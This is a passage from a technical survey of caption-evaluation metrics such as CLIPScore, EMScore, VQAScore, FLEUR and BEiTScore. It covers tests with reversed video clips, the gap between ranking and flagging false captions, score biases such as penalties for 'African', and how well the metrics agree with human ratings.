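The proof concerns the order of the frames, not the words. "A woman hands a boy an umbrella, and then he opens it" and "A boy opens an umbrella, and then a woman hands it to him" have different embeddings, so EMScore can score them differently. But the difference between their scores is the same whether the clip runs forwards or backwards. EMScore could rank the first caption higher because people usually open an umbrella after receiving it, and that ranking would be correct for most videos.

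A test that changes only the captions can't show that a metric uses the order of the frames. In *VideoComp*, Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues (2025) built such a test from videos with several described events. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to shuffle the sentences of each description and add linking words such as "then" to keep the text fluent. Their evaluation sets contain 280 reordered descriptions of everyday activities and 409 of cooking. A metric that ignores frame order could still do well on the cooking videos by favoring descriptions in which chopping comes before frying. If a description is longer than the text window, shuffling also changes which sentences fit in it, so the score can change for a reason unrelated to the order of events.

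Kim and colleagues also propose a training loss that penalizes a model when a reordered description scores higher than the original. A model that averages its frames can learn from this loss which orders of events are usual, but not which order a particular clip shows.

### Tests with reversed clips

Reversing the video as well makes the shortcut useless. For *Reversed in Time*, Du, Liu and Jin (2024) collected videos of actions that have an opposite, such as opening and closing a laptop, and reversed each one. Annotators rejected reversals that would look absurd, such as garbage flying out of a can, and wrote a separate caption for each remaining version. In one test, a model has to choose between the two captions for a clip, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

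| Model | Right caption |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.5% |
| InternVideo2, a video model | 51.0% |
| UMT, a video model, fine-tuned on this dataset | 51.3% |
| UMT, also contrasted with reversed clips in training | 54.2% |
| Tarsier 2, a multimodal language model | 59.5% |
| Tarsier 2 after TARA training | 77.9% |

Du and colleagues report the first four results. The proof implies exactly 50% for CLIP with averaged frames, and sampling or ties could explain why the reported result is half a point lower. The results for InternVideo2 and UMT are more informative. These models process frames together and could in principle use their order, but they hardly do so.

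Du and colleagues also report that giving UMT information about each frame's position raises its accuracy from 50.6% to 54.2%. However, all eight figures for the version without this information exactly match those for a version trained on a single frame. The two may be the same experiment, in which case the improvement could come from the extra frames.

Opposite actions aren't always exact reversals. People tend to open and close doors with different movements, and a single frame might show which one they are doing. *Chirality in Action* (2025) collects natural examples like this, and the proof doesn't apply to them. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) used them to test whether models rank clips of the right action above clips of its opposite. Averaged CLIP frames scored 52.0, 51.0 and 48.4 on the three parts of the collection, where chance is 50,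 even though a method that ignores frame order could do better on these clips.

Bagad and Zisserman also developed TARA, the training method in the last row of the table. They fine-tuned Tarsier 2 to produce embeddings, using 20,000 text examples and no video. Some examples contrast a sentence with one about the opposite action. The score is still a single cosine between one vector for the clip and one for the caption, but it can reflect the direction of an action if the encoder takes the frames in order.

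People find reversed clips difficult too. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) builds on a study in which ten people watched 360 short clips in both directions and judged which way each was playing. They were wrong about 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. Multimodal language models show a similar bias. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a reversed time-lapse of a construction site that looks like a demolition, but models describe it as "being constructed". In six of the seven models tested, wrong answers for reversed clips matched the original event about twice as often as random errors would.

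### Why direction is still hard for newer encoders

Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, measured how differently a recent model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, represents the two directions. Let v and v′ be the vectors of a clip and its reversal, and c and c′ those of their captions. Adding up the amounts by which each clip's own caption beats the other one gives

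$$(v\cdot c-v\cdot c')+(v'\cdot c'-v'\cdot c)=(v-v')\cdot(c-c')$$

With averaged frames, v and v′ are equal and the sum is zero, so if the right caption leads for one clip, the right caption for the other trails by the same amount. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the difference between the two caption vectors has an average length of 0.67, the difference between the two clip vectors averages 0.29, and the cosine between these differences averages 0.089. Multiplying these averages gives a combined lead of roughly 0.017 across the two decisions. The model encodes some information about direction, but its video and caption vectors represent it in almost unrelated ways, as CLIP's vectors do with colors and objects.

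Confusing a clip with its reversal matters little in an ordinary search. Given a caption, the model finds the right clip 89.5% of the time when the collection contains no reversed copies, but only 55.5% of the time when it does. Oyama and colleagues trained the model to move each clip's vector away from that of its reversal, in the direction of the difference between their captions. This raised accuracy with reversed copies to 63.2% and left the model's average on six general search benchmarks unchanged. But on one collection of opposite actions, the model got worse at telling the right action from unrelated ones, mainly when they shared a verb but had different objects.

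Vinoground is a test like Winoground, but with two video clips and two captions that differ in the order of events. The training raised the Group score on Vinoground by 2.4 points, but the score stayed below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

Video encoders also differ in how sensitive they are to frame order. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured how much reversing a clip changes its embedding and how often the model's prediction flips to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. The V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting parts of a video's representation, scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism on a combination of the two measures. A caption metric would still need a text encoder whose vectors represent direction in the same way.

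Replacing the encoder can also bring back the length problem. Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025) knew of no earlier caption metric with a video encoder, so in *VC-Inspector* they made one by using ViCLIP in the CLIPScore formula. Its scores agreed with human ratings better than EMScore's did, but ViCLIP takes only 32 tokens of text, less than half of CLIP's limit. If a caption describes several events, the later ones could easily come after the 32nd token.

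Other metrics compare lists of events instead of embeddings. *Facial Dynamics in Video* (2025) proposes Temporal Event Matching, which extracts the events from a candidate caption and a human-written reference, then finds the longest series of events that occurs in the same order in both. If a caption reverses the two events of the umbrella clip, that series has one event instead of two, so the score falls even though nothing is missing. But the metric needs the reference caption to supply the correct order.

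## What the usual tests of a metric leave out

Most of the results so far concern ranking, which tests whether a metric scores a true caption above a false one for the same picture. Someone with only one caption must instead decide from a single score whether to flag it as false. When researchers introduce a metric, they usually emphasize a third test, its agreement with human ratings. A metric can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

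### Ranking two captions and flagging one

The benchmark nocaps-FOIL applies FOIL's noun replacements to captions from nocaps, a collection with many objects outside COCO's categories. Gomes and colleagues used it to test both ranking and flagging. They measured ranking by pairwise accuracy, and flagging by AUC and average precision. AUC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen true caption scores above a randomly chosen false one, even if they belong to different images. Average precision comes from sorting all the captions by score and is high if there are few mistakes near the top of the list. Random scores would give about 50 on all three measures.

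| Metric | Pairwise accuracy | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | 87.5% | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| CLIPScore (ViT-L) | 90.7% | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| PAC-S (ViT-B) | 91.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| PAC-S++ (ViT-B) | 92.8% | 77.9 | 74.2 |
| SPECS | 97.0% | 74.3 | 71.1 |

With the smaller model, CLIPScore ranks seven pairs in eight correctly, but its AUC is only 73.7. The gap arises because some pictures get higher scores than others whatever the caption says. Suppose that each score has a part that is the same for both captions of an image, with variance σ_b², and a part specific to the caption, with variance σ_w². Suppose also that true captions score δ higher on average and that everything follows a bell curve. Then

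$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_w^2}}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The shared part cancels when the two captions belong to the same picture, so σ_b appears only in the AUC.

For CLIPScore, the two results correspond to z = 1.15 and z = 0.634. The square of their ratio is 3.29, so the total variance is 3.29 times the caption-specific variance, and about 70% of the total is unrelated to the choice of caption. For SPECS, the same calculation gives 88%. Because this share is larger for SPECS, it can beat CLIPScore by almost ten points at ranking and still be no better at flagging.

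Under these assumptions, even the best fixed cut-off for CLIPScore would misjudge about a third of the captions in a set where half are false. Real collections may contain fewer errors. If one caption in ten were false, the same cut-off would catch two thirds of the false ones, but more than four fifths of the captions it flagged as false would be true.

Pairwise accuracy is the right measure for choosing between two draft captions for one picture, and AUC is the right measure for filtering a dataset or warning a reader. Unfamiliar objects don't explain CLIPScore's low AUC, which is lower for captions about the kinds of objects in COCO (70.0) than for captions about other kinds (78.6), perhaps because CLIP was trained on data from the web and not on COCO.

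### What else changes the score

Two studies measured how much CLIPScore and PAC-S vary for reasons unrelated to truth. They share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, used 5,000 COCO images and simple captions such as "There is a chair". Adding a cultural adjective lowered the score. "African" lowered CLIPScore by 5.5% and PAC-S by 4.8%, while "Arabian" lowered them by 4.9% and 5.3%. Scores for captions with "American" and "European" stayed closest to those for the plain caption.

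Scores also depend on the kind of object. The abstract of their paper reports a 20–30% preference for large objects and animals, but that figure doesn't appear in the detailed results. In those results, animals get the highest average scores, while captions that correctly name a person score 16.2% below the mean with CLIPScore and 11.6% below it with PAC-S. A filter with a fixed cut-off would therefore discard more true captions of people than of animals.

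Their test of "left" and "right" shows how an irrelevant influence can hide an error. For pictures with one object to the left of another, such as a bicycle and a toothbrush, they compared three captions:

| Caption | True? | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle left of a toothbrush | Yes | 0.2301 | 0.6670 |
| A toothbrush right of a bicycle | Yes | 0.2337 | 0.6620 |
| A bicycle right of a toothbrush | No | 0.2340 | 0.6626 |

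The false caption gets almost the same average score as the reworded true one. Both contain "right" where the original has "left", so the scores seem to depend on the word rather than on how the objects are arranged.

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, extended this work to five metrics. Besides CLIPScore and PAC-S, they tested UMIC, FLEUR (which gets its score from a multimodal language model) and a judge built on GPT-5. They edited images and captions in ways that shouldn't affect a caption's quality and measured the median change in score. To check the edits, they showed each of 480 pairs of versions to three people. For 97.3% of the pairs, at least two of the three found both versions acceptable, and for 96.6%, at least two had no preference.

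The next table shows their results alongside some from Charles and colleagues and from Yao and colleagues' earlier experiment on wrong verbs. The first two rows give the range of changes across all five metrics, and the other rows give the change in CLIPScore.

| Edit | Change in score | Does the caption become false? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the object from top left to bottom right | +7% to +9% | No | Agarwal and colleagues |
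| Flip the image vertically | +6% to +8% | No | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Add "cheap" | +2.0% | The picture can't settle it | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Add "expensive" | −6.2% | The picture can't settle it | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Add "African" | −7% | The picture can't settle it | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Make the image grey | −2.6% | No | Charles and colleagues |
| Put the words in random order | −10% | It stops being a sentence | Charles and colleagues |
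| Replace the verb with an implausible one | −5% | Yes | Yao and colleagues |

Moving an object across the frame changes the score more than using the wrong verb in the caption does. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different images and captions, but it helps explain why a single score is such weak evidence of whether a caption is true.

It isn't clear why position matters. Charles and colleagues mirrored their images left to right and found no change in the average CLIPScore, so which side the object is on is probably not the cause. The cause might be the object's height in the frame or traces of the editing. Agarwal and colleagues looked for such traces and report that the effect remained after they removed the worst cases. They also blurred the original images, which changed the scores much less than moving the object did.

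CLIPScore penalises "African" but rises by about 1% with "American" or "European", even though, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the picture supports an American bed no better than an African one. The penalty therefore can't be defended as a general penalty for unsupported adjectives. They found the same ordering in captions that people had written naturally, where "African" scored about 5% below matched captions with "American" or "European". I think a weaker defence is still possible, because most of the photographs may really come from Western homes, which would make "American" the better guess. But CLIPScore would then be measuring what usually goes with a picture, which may be false of the picture being captioned.

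Part of the effect also seems to come from the text encoder alone. Adjectives nearer the negative end of a positive–negative direction in CLIP's text space tend to lower the score more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

Such shifts harm ranking less than flagging, because they can change the order of two captions only when they affect the two scores by different amounts. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often this would happen for two captioning systems whose average CLIPScores differ by 0.7%. Moving the object reversed the order in about 36% of cases, flipping the image in 28%, and adding a cultural adjective in 16%. Their formula counts reversals on single images, so rankings on a leaderboard that averages over thousands of images should be more stable.

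They also propose a correction that needs no retraining. For each kind of edit T, it measures how far the score of an image x and caption c typically moves, Δ(x, c; T), and subtracts a weighted sum of these movements:

$$\hat S(x,c)=S(x,c)-\lambda\sum_{T}w_T\,\Delta(x,c;T)$$

They choose λ so that the corrected score still agrees with UMIC and FLEUR almost as well as before. The correction reduced the typical shift from 6.8% to 3.1% for spatial edits and from 3.4% to 2.2% for cultural adjectives. But every Δ is an absolute value, so the correction can only lower a score. It penalizes unstable scores and can't restore the points that a caption lost for mentioning Africa. It also adds no information about who handed the umbrella to whom.

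### Error bounds and suspect words

Another approach is to keep CLIPScore but state how far to trust it. In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) make several versions of the image with some patches hidden and several of the caption with some content words hidden, then score every combination. A word is suspect if the score tends to rise when it is hidden.

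In symbols, let v_t be the average change in CLIPScore when mask t hides the set of words W_t. The suspicion score of word j is the average change over all the masks that hide it:

$$V[j]=\frac{\sum_{t:\,j\in W_t}v_t}{\text{number of masks that hide word }j}$$

The method marks a word if this score, mapped to the range 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold λ. The user picks a tolerable error rate α and a small probability δ, and conformal risk control uses labelled examples to find a value of λ whose true error rate R stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

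On FOIL, Gomes and colleagues limited the false discovery rate, the share of marks that are wrong. These are their results with a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION's data:

| Limit on wrong marks | Wrong marks in the test | Replaced words found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 40.2% |
| 50% | 50.3% | 48.8% |

The share of the method's marks that are wrong stays very close to the limit set for it, but the method finds fewer than half of the replaced words even when that limit is 50%. A larger model found 51.4% of them at the 20% limit. A method that uses CLIP's gradients instead found 83.6%, but without a guarantee on its errors. The threshold from FOIL also worked on nocaps-FOIL, where 18.6% of the marks were wrong.

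The guarantee holds only if new captions resemble the labelled ones. For example, a threshold set on long captions is too strict for short ones. The choice of which error rate to limit also matters. On Rich-HF, a set of image prompts that can each contain several errors, Gomes and colleagues limited the share of correct words that the method marks as wrong. The method found 62.6% of the wrong words, but only 31.2% of the words it marked were wrong, because correct words are much more common.

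Hiding words is also a poor way to find a role swap. If a caption says "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" when the woman hands it to the boy, every noun still names something in the clip, so removing one should usually lower the score, just as removing a correct word would. Hiding words can't locate an omission either, because the caption has no word for the missing detail.

The same masked scores give an interval around each CLIPScore. Gomes and colleagues adjust the widths of these intervals so that wider ones go with larger errors. They don't aim for intervals that contain the human rating with a stated probability, because CLIPScore and human ratings use different scales. On VICR, a set of human ratings of captions, the adjustment raised the correlation between width and error from 0.22 to 0.36. On Flickr8K-Expert, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.13 with the smaller model and fell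 from 0.24 to 0.23 with the larger one. A wide interval is therefore a weak sign that the score may be wrong, and the caption's true quality may lie outside it.

### Agreement with human ratings

The usual measure of agreement between a metric and human raters is Kendall's τ. It is the share of caption pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.512 means that they agree on about 76% of pairs. Researchers often multiply τ by 100, and they handle ties in several ways.

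On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 image–caption pairs, Hessel and colleagues reported a score of 51.2 for CLIPScore's agreement with human ratings. Gomes and colleagues measured 52.3 for CLIPScore and 54.3 for PAC-S. People wrote the captions, but many of them for a different photograph, so a metric can get much of its agreement by giving low scores to captions that belong to another scene, which CLIP is trained to do.

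VATEX-EVAL, the video set that Shi and colleagues built to test EMScore, has a similar make-up. Each of its 3,000 videos has six captions: one that a person wrote for the video, two from captioning models, and three from other videos. Three people rated each caption's consistency with the video from 1 to 5, which gave 54,000 ratings. EMScore's τ with these ratings is 0.232, while the raters' τ with each other is 0.568. Even so, EMScore without references does about as well as BLEU-1, which counts single words, does with four references.

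Shi and colleagues call the three captions from other videos low-quality, but the raters hardly agreed:

| Source of the caption | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A person, for this video | 4.75 |
| Two captioning models | 3.92 and 4.00 |
| Other videos | 3.92, 3.85 and 3.79 |

Half of the set consists of captions from other videos, and raters scored them almost as high as captions that a model wrote for the video itself. Some may have fit the video by chance, because Shi and colleagues picked them by adversarial matching, which looks for wrong captions that resemble right ones. The raters may also have been lenient with captions on roughly the right topic. In either case, ratings like these are of little use for testing whether a metric can detect one wrong detail.

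### Better at spotting errors, no closer to the ratings

The clearest evidence that ratings miss this ability comes from an experiment by Gomes and colleagues. They trained two versions of their metric, BEiTScore, which reads the image and the caption together. One version learned only from human ratings. The other learned to tell true captions from false ones before learning from the same ratings. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with CLIPScore for comparison.

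| Test | CLIPScore (ViT-B) | BEiTScore, ratings only | BEiTScore, false captions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICR, τ × 100 | 70.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| Flickr8K-Expert, τ × 100 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Composite (another set of ratings), τ × 100 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| nocaps-FOIL, pairwise accuracy | 87.5% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| nocaps-FOIL, AUC | 73.7 | 73.1 | 86.3 |
| nocaps-FOIL, average precision | 70.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

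Training on false captions raised average precision by 15 points but agreement with the ratings in VICR by only half a point. Gomes and colleagues say that on the rating benchmarks alone, this training "appears redundant".

The version trained only on ratings beats CLIPScore by seven points on VICR, but its AUC and average precision on nocaps-FOIL are practically the same as CLIPScore's. Its better agreement with people improved how it ranks captions but not how well it flags errors.

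One reason to discount the 15-point gain somewhat is that the metric's training data included false captions from FOIL, and nocaps-FOIL creates its errors in the same way. But most of the gain seems to carry over to objects outside COCO's categories, most of which the training did not cover. Average precision on captions about these objects rose from 73.5 to 84.5, compared with 70.0 to 85.8 for objects in COCO's categories.

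### Errors that captioners really make

Liu and Wan had people mark the errors that captioning models had made, instead of planting errors in true captions. They took 200 videos of everyday activities from ActivityNet and 100 cooking videos from YouCook2, and collected captions from six models for each group. Three graduate students annotated every caption. They found factual errors in 87% of the paragraphs, 56% of the sentences and 15% of the words.

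Those rates are for captioners from 2023 and earlier, but the mix of errors is still useful. In the ActivityNet captions, 38.1% of the errors concerned actions, 25.5% people and 19.9% objects. In the cooking captions, 92.3% concerned objects. A test that replaces nouns therefore suits cooking videos much better than videos of everyday life.

Liu and Wan then correlated several metrics with the students' 1-to-5 ratings of each paragraph's factual accuracy. The metrics in this table compare the text only with the video. The last column, from the Liu and Wan preprint, gives pairwise accuracy on ActivityNet-FOIL.

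| Metric | Correlation, ActivityNet | Correlation, YouCook2 | ActivityNet-FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 0.253 | 0.337 | 89.5% |
| FactVC | 0.462 | 0.408 | 91.0% |

EMScore reaches 89.5% on the artificial errors, but its correlation of 0.253 on the real ones accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Besides using real errors, the correlation test compares captions of different videos, so irrelevant differences between the videos also affect the result. Still, FactVC's lead over EMScore is tiny on the artificial errors and large on the real ones.

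Liu and Wan built their own metric, FactVC, from EMScore by dropping the recall part and giving three quarters of the weight to the precision of single words. They also fine-tuned CLIP's projection layers on true sentences and on false versions with a changed person, action, object or adjective. The new formula alone scored 0.349 on ActivityNet, against 0.305 for EMScore with the same CLIP model. Fine-tuning on only matching videos and sentences raised this to 0.427, and adding the false sentences raised it to 0.462. More than half of the improvement from fine-tuning therefore came from better-matched training data.

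They repeated the exercise for images, using five models' captions of 200 COCO pictures. CLIPScore's correlation with whether a caption contained any error was 0.220, below the 0.300 for CIDEr, which compares each caption with human-written ones.

Liu and Wan told their annotators to ignore anything a caption left out and to judge each sentence without considering the order of events. Their results therefore don't cover omissions or events described in the wrong order.

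For *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), a team at the data company Deccan AI had annotators correct captions instead of grading them. Six recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, described 196 short clips. Each description had an overview of the whole clip and a timeline of separate windows. The annotators accepted 752 of the 1,144 overviews as written and rejected the other 392.

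Khedia and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could separate the accepted overviews from the rejected ones. They used the other models' approved descriptions of the same clip as references. An AUC of 0.5 means a score does no better than chance.

| Score | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473–0.546 |
| CIDEr-style score | 0.528 | 0.488–0.567 |
| Length of the overview | 0.524 | 0.486–0.562 |
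| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, with the video | 0.558 | 0.519–0.597 |

Only the judge did reliably better than chance. Its result may understate its accuracy, since it counted defects in the timeline as well as the overview. It also judged some of its own captions, and found fewer defects in them than in any other model's. BLEU-4 and the CIDEr-style score got 0.520 and 0.526 when comparing overviews of the same clip, so their failure doesn't come from variation between clips, unlike CLIPScore's failure on nocaps-FOIL.

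Khedia and colleagues did not run CLIPScore or EMScore, but they argue that such metrics would lower a caption's score only slightly for naming the right objects in the wrong order or mistaking a camera movement for a movement in the scene, because the frames contain everything the caption mentions. One of their examples, a clip of one person wiping a tiled wall with a cloth and a green bottle, makes this plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the person's two hands as two people squeezing and twisting the cloth together, but the cloth, bottle and marble floor it mentioned are all in the clip.

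But this is still an argument rather than a finding, and part of it fits their own data poorly. They recorded errors of order in only 1.0% of the captions, even when annotators checked each window, compared with 33.9% for factual errors such as a wrong object, action or count. An embedding score might catch some of these factual errors. But it would miss the end of many overviews, because CLIP cuts off its input at around 60 words and the median overview is 64 to 95 words long, depending on the model.

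The study also suggests that a single human rating for a whole caption can miss errors that the same person would find on a closer reading. The same annotators recorded camera errors in 2.7% of captions when they read the overview and in 12.8% when they went through the windows. They rejected at least one window for 35.1% of the overviews they accepted. Part of the difference in camera errors arose because the form asked for a camera description in every window, which produced more claims that could be wrong. But annotators also recorded factual errors and omissions about one and a half times as often in the windows, and the form had no such extra field for those.

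## What changes when a metric reads image and text together

If CLIPScore misses errors about who did what because CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, a model that processes them together should do better. If the cause is CLIP's training, in which most of the wrong captions describe unrelated scenes, training on captions with subtle errors should help. Several newer metrics make one or both changes. Both help, but how much each contributes depends on the size of the model.

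These metrics use a cross-encoder, a model that takes in the image and the text together before it gives a score.

### A question that contains the caption

VQAScore measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the caption describes. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, compute it in four steps:

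1. A program puts the caption into a fixed question: Does this figure show "A boy hands a woman an umbrella"? Please answer yes or no.
2. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors for its patches, instead of one vector for the whole picture.
3. A language model processes these vectors together with the words of the question.
4. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

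With i for the image, t for the caption and q(t) for the question, this is

$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t)=P(\text{Yes}\mid i,q(t))$$

UniEval works in much the same way, with a document in place of the picture.

Scoring a caption by the probability of "Yes", rather than by the answer alone, matters because these models answer "Yes" too easily. In one set of questions about Winoground's pictures, LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". If only the answer counted, two captions that both got a "Yes" would tie, but with probabilities, a caption that scores 0.9 still ranks above one that scores 0.7.

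Lin and colleagues also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model derived from T5. They report Winoground Group Scores of 7.8% for CLIPScore with a large CLIP model, 29.8% for VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5, and 46.0% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5. All three use a CLIP image encoder, so the patch vectors must contain a good deal of information about who does what that is missing from CLIPScore's single cosine. This fits the earlier result that simple classifiers can identify which object has which colour from CLIP's image vectors, even though the cosine doesn't reflect it.

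The gap between the two versions of VQAScore may also reflect how each one combines the picture and the question. In LLaVA-1.5, the picture's vectors come before the question and can't change in response to it, while CLIP-FlanT5 lets the picture and the question influence each other. Lin and colleagues used the same image encoder and training recipe for both. But the language models also differ, and FlanT5 had already trained on more than 400 language datasets, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

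For video, Lin and colleagues average VQAScore over the frames, so a clip and its reversal get the same score, as they do with EMScore. Reading the image and text together doesn't fix this if the model reads only one frame at a time.

### Models that write a mark

*FLEUR* (2024) asks LLaVA to grade a caption between 0 and 1. The model tends to write the same few numbers over and over, which produces ties, so FLEUR uses the probabilities of all the digits it could have written. If p(i, j) is the probability of digit i at the j-th decimal place, then

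$$\text{FLEUR}=\sum_{j=1}^{2}10^{-j}\sum_{i=0}^{9}i\,p(i,j)$$

If the first decimal is 8 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, and the second is 0 or 5 with equal probability, the score is 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.785. A second caption that shifts a little probability from 8 to 7 gets a slightly lower score, even if the model would write the same number for both captions.

This smoothing raises FLEUR's agreement with people from 26.0% to 61.3% on the part of the Pascal-50S benchmark where a metric must predict which of two correct, human-written captions people prefer. Guessing would give 50%. The raw marks probably fall far below that because ties count as failures.

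Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built *EXPERT* by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on human ratings of captions. They also had GPT-4o write more than 42,000 explanations of those ratings, covering fluency, relevance and descriptiveness, and trained the model to write similar ones. EXPERT gives its score before its explanation, so the explanation can't change the score. *G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2025), a metric based on GPT-4o, instead has the model reason about the caption before it writes a score from 0 to 100.

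An overall quality score still combines accuracy with other qualities. Kim and colleagues examined the 100 captions where EXPERT's score differed most from the human score. EXPERT scored 45 of them too low, although they were generally accurate but lacked detail, and 17 too high, although they contained incorrect details. Tong and colleagues partly address this problem for video by rating accuracy and completeness separately.

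### A smaller model trained on false captions

These language models take a lot of compute to run, so Gomes and colleagues built BEiTScore from BEiT-3, a much smaller cross-encoder. BEiT-3 passes image patches and words through the same attention layers, where each can incorporate information from all the others. The base version, BEiTScore-B, has 222 million parameters, and the large version, BEiTScore-L, has 675 million. Both start from a model already trained to answer questions about images.

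Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to tell true captions from false ones. The language model Qwen3 creates false captions by changing the nouns, actions, counts or spatial relations in true ones, or by swapping roles. Role swaps make up about 118,500 training pairs. Gomes and colleagues also add captions with repeated or shuffled words, and real captions of other images that a retrieval model rates as similar. In the second stage, the model learns to predict human ratings.

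They also trained both sizes without the first stage, which helps separate the effect of reading image and text together from the effect of training on false captions. The table gives results for SugarCrepe's object swaps, where the false caption exchanges two nouns.

| Metric | Reads image and text | Trained on generated false captions | Accuracy on object swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | Separately | No | 61.2% |
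| CLIPScore (ViT-L) | Separately | No | 61.6% |
| BEiTScore-B, ratings only | Together | No | 69.4% |
| BEiTScore-B | Together | Yes | 80.0% |
| BEiTScore-L, ratings only | Together | No | 83.3% |
| BEiTScore-L | Together | Yes | 88.6% |
| VQAScore | Together | No | 82.9% |
| FLEUR | Together | No | 86.5% |
| EXPERT | Together | No | 89.8% |
| People | | | 99.0% |

Reading image and text together helps the smaller model only slightly by itself. Trained on ratings alone, BEiTScore-B gets 69.4%, two points above CLIPScore with LongCLIP, which is a dual encoder. Training on the false captions as well adds 10.6 points. The larger model, BEiTScore-L, gets most of its improvement without the false captions. It reaches 83.3% with ratings alone, and the false captions add 5.3 points.

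Increasing model size helps cross-encoders much more than dual encoders. A larger CLIP model leaves CLIPScore's accuracy on these swaps almost unchanged, while a larger BEiT-3 raises accuracy by 14 points even without false captions. I think this is the best evidence that separate encoding holds CLIPScore back. But BEiT-3 and CLIP also differ in their earlier training, and answering questions about pictures may itself teach a model to tell who is doing what, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate encoding.

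Hsieh and colleagues showed in fine-tuning experiments that changing only the training also helps dual encoders. A cross-encoder trained on false captions can still fail, as UMIC did on captions that Ahmadi and Agrawal made from a model's wrong answers.

The small differences at the top of the table mean little. SugarCrepe has only 246 object swaps, so EXPERT's lead over BEiTScore-L comes from about three pairs.

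Large language models also do well at flagging a single false caption without being trained for it. On nocaps-FOIL, FLEUR's AUC is 88.7, although nobody trained it to score captions. BEiTScore-L reaches 75.5 when trained on ratings alone, about the same as CLIPScore with its larger model, and 88.8 when false captions are added to the training data. Training on false captions seems to give a small cross-encoder an ability that a model 20 times its size already has.

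The extra training has drawbacks. When SugarCrepe replaces an object instead of swapping two, BEiTScore-B gets 90.1%, while CLIPScore, which is much smaller and takes less compute, gets 93.6%. EXPERT gets 89.7%, so it is no better at detecting a wrong noun on SugarCrepe than a swapped one. But on nocaps-FOIL, which also replaces nouns, EXPERT gets 98.5% and CLIPScore 87.5%. It isn't clear why the ranking reverses.

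BEiTScore may also do well on role swaps partly because the false captions in the test resemble its training data. The prompts that generated the swaps for training and for LongCapVLCP contain the same examples of absurd captions. On LongCapVLCP's swaps, the false-caption stage raises accuracy by 20.5 points for the smaller model and 22.6 for the larger one. On SugarCrepe, whose swaps are more plausible, the gains are at most half as large, so the model has probably learned something about absurdity as well as roles.

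### Winoground puts the metrics in a different order

EXPERT and FLEUR do much worse on Winoground than their results on SugarCrepe would suggest. These are the results from Gomes and colleagues:

| Metric | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | 35.5% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| EXPERT | 40.0% | 46.0% | 28.3% |
| FLEUR | 40.0% | 45.3% | 28.8% |
| BEiTScore-L | 55.5% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
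| VQAScore | 60.8% | 55.3% | 44.8% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The Text Score measures the ability to grade captions more directly than the Group Score does. It rises from 35.5% with CLIPScore to 60.8% with VQAScore, while EXPERT and FLEUR gain only 4.5 points. VQAScore's Group Score is five times CLIPScore's, which exaggerates the improvement for this purpose.

If a metric ranks the two captions correctly for a share p of the images, and its errors are independent, its Text Score would be p², because the Text Score requires two correct rankings. VQAScore's 82.9% on SugarCrepe would then give a Text Score of 69%, not far above its actual 60.8%. EXPERT's 89.8% on SugarCrepe would give 81%, twice its actual Text Score.

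Winoground contains many kinds of difficulty besides swapped nouns, so we'd expect some drop. LLaVA may contribute, since VQAScore also gets a Text Score of only 45.5% when it uses LLaVA-1.5. EXPERT and FLEUR may also benefit from the wording of SugarCrepe's captions. Hsieh and colleagues balanced those captions against two text-only models, but a language model with 13 billion parameters may detect odd phrasing that smaller models miss. One could check this by giving each metric the same captions with a blank picture. If its accuracy stayed well above 50%, the metric could often pick the correct caption from the wording alone.

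### Judging captions of video

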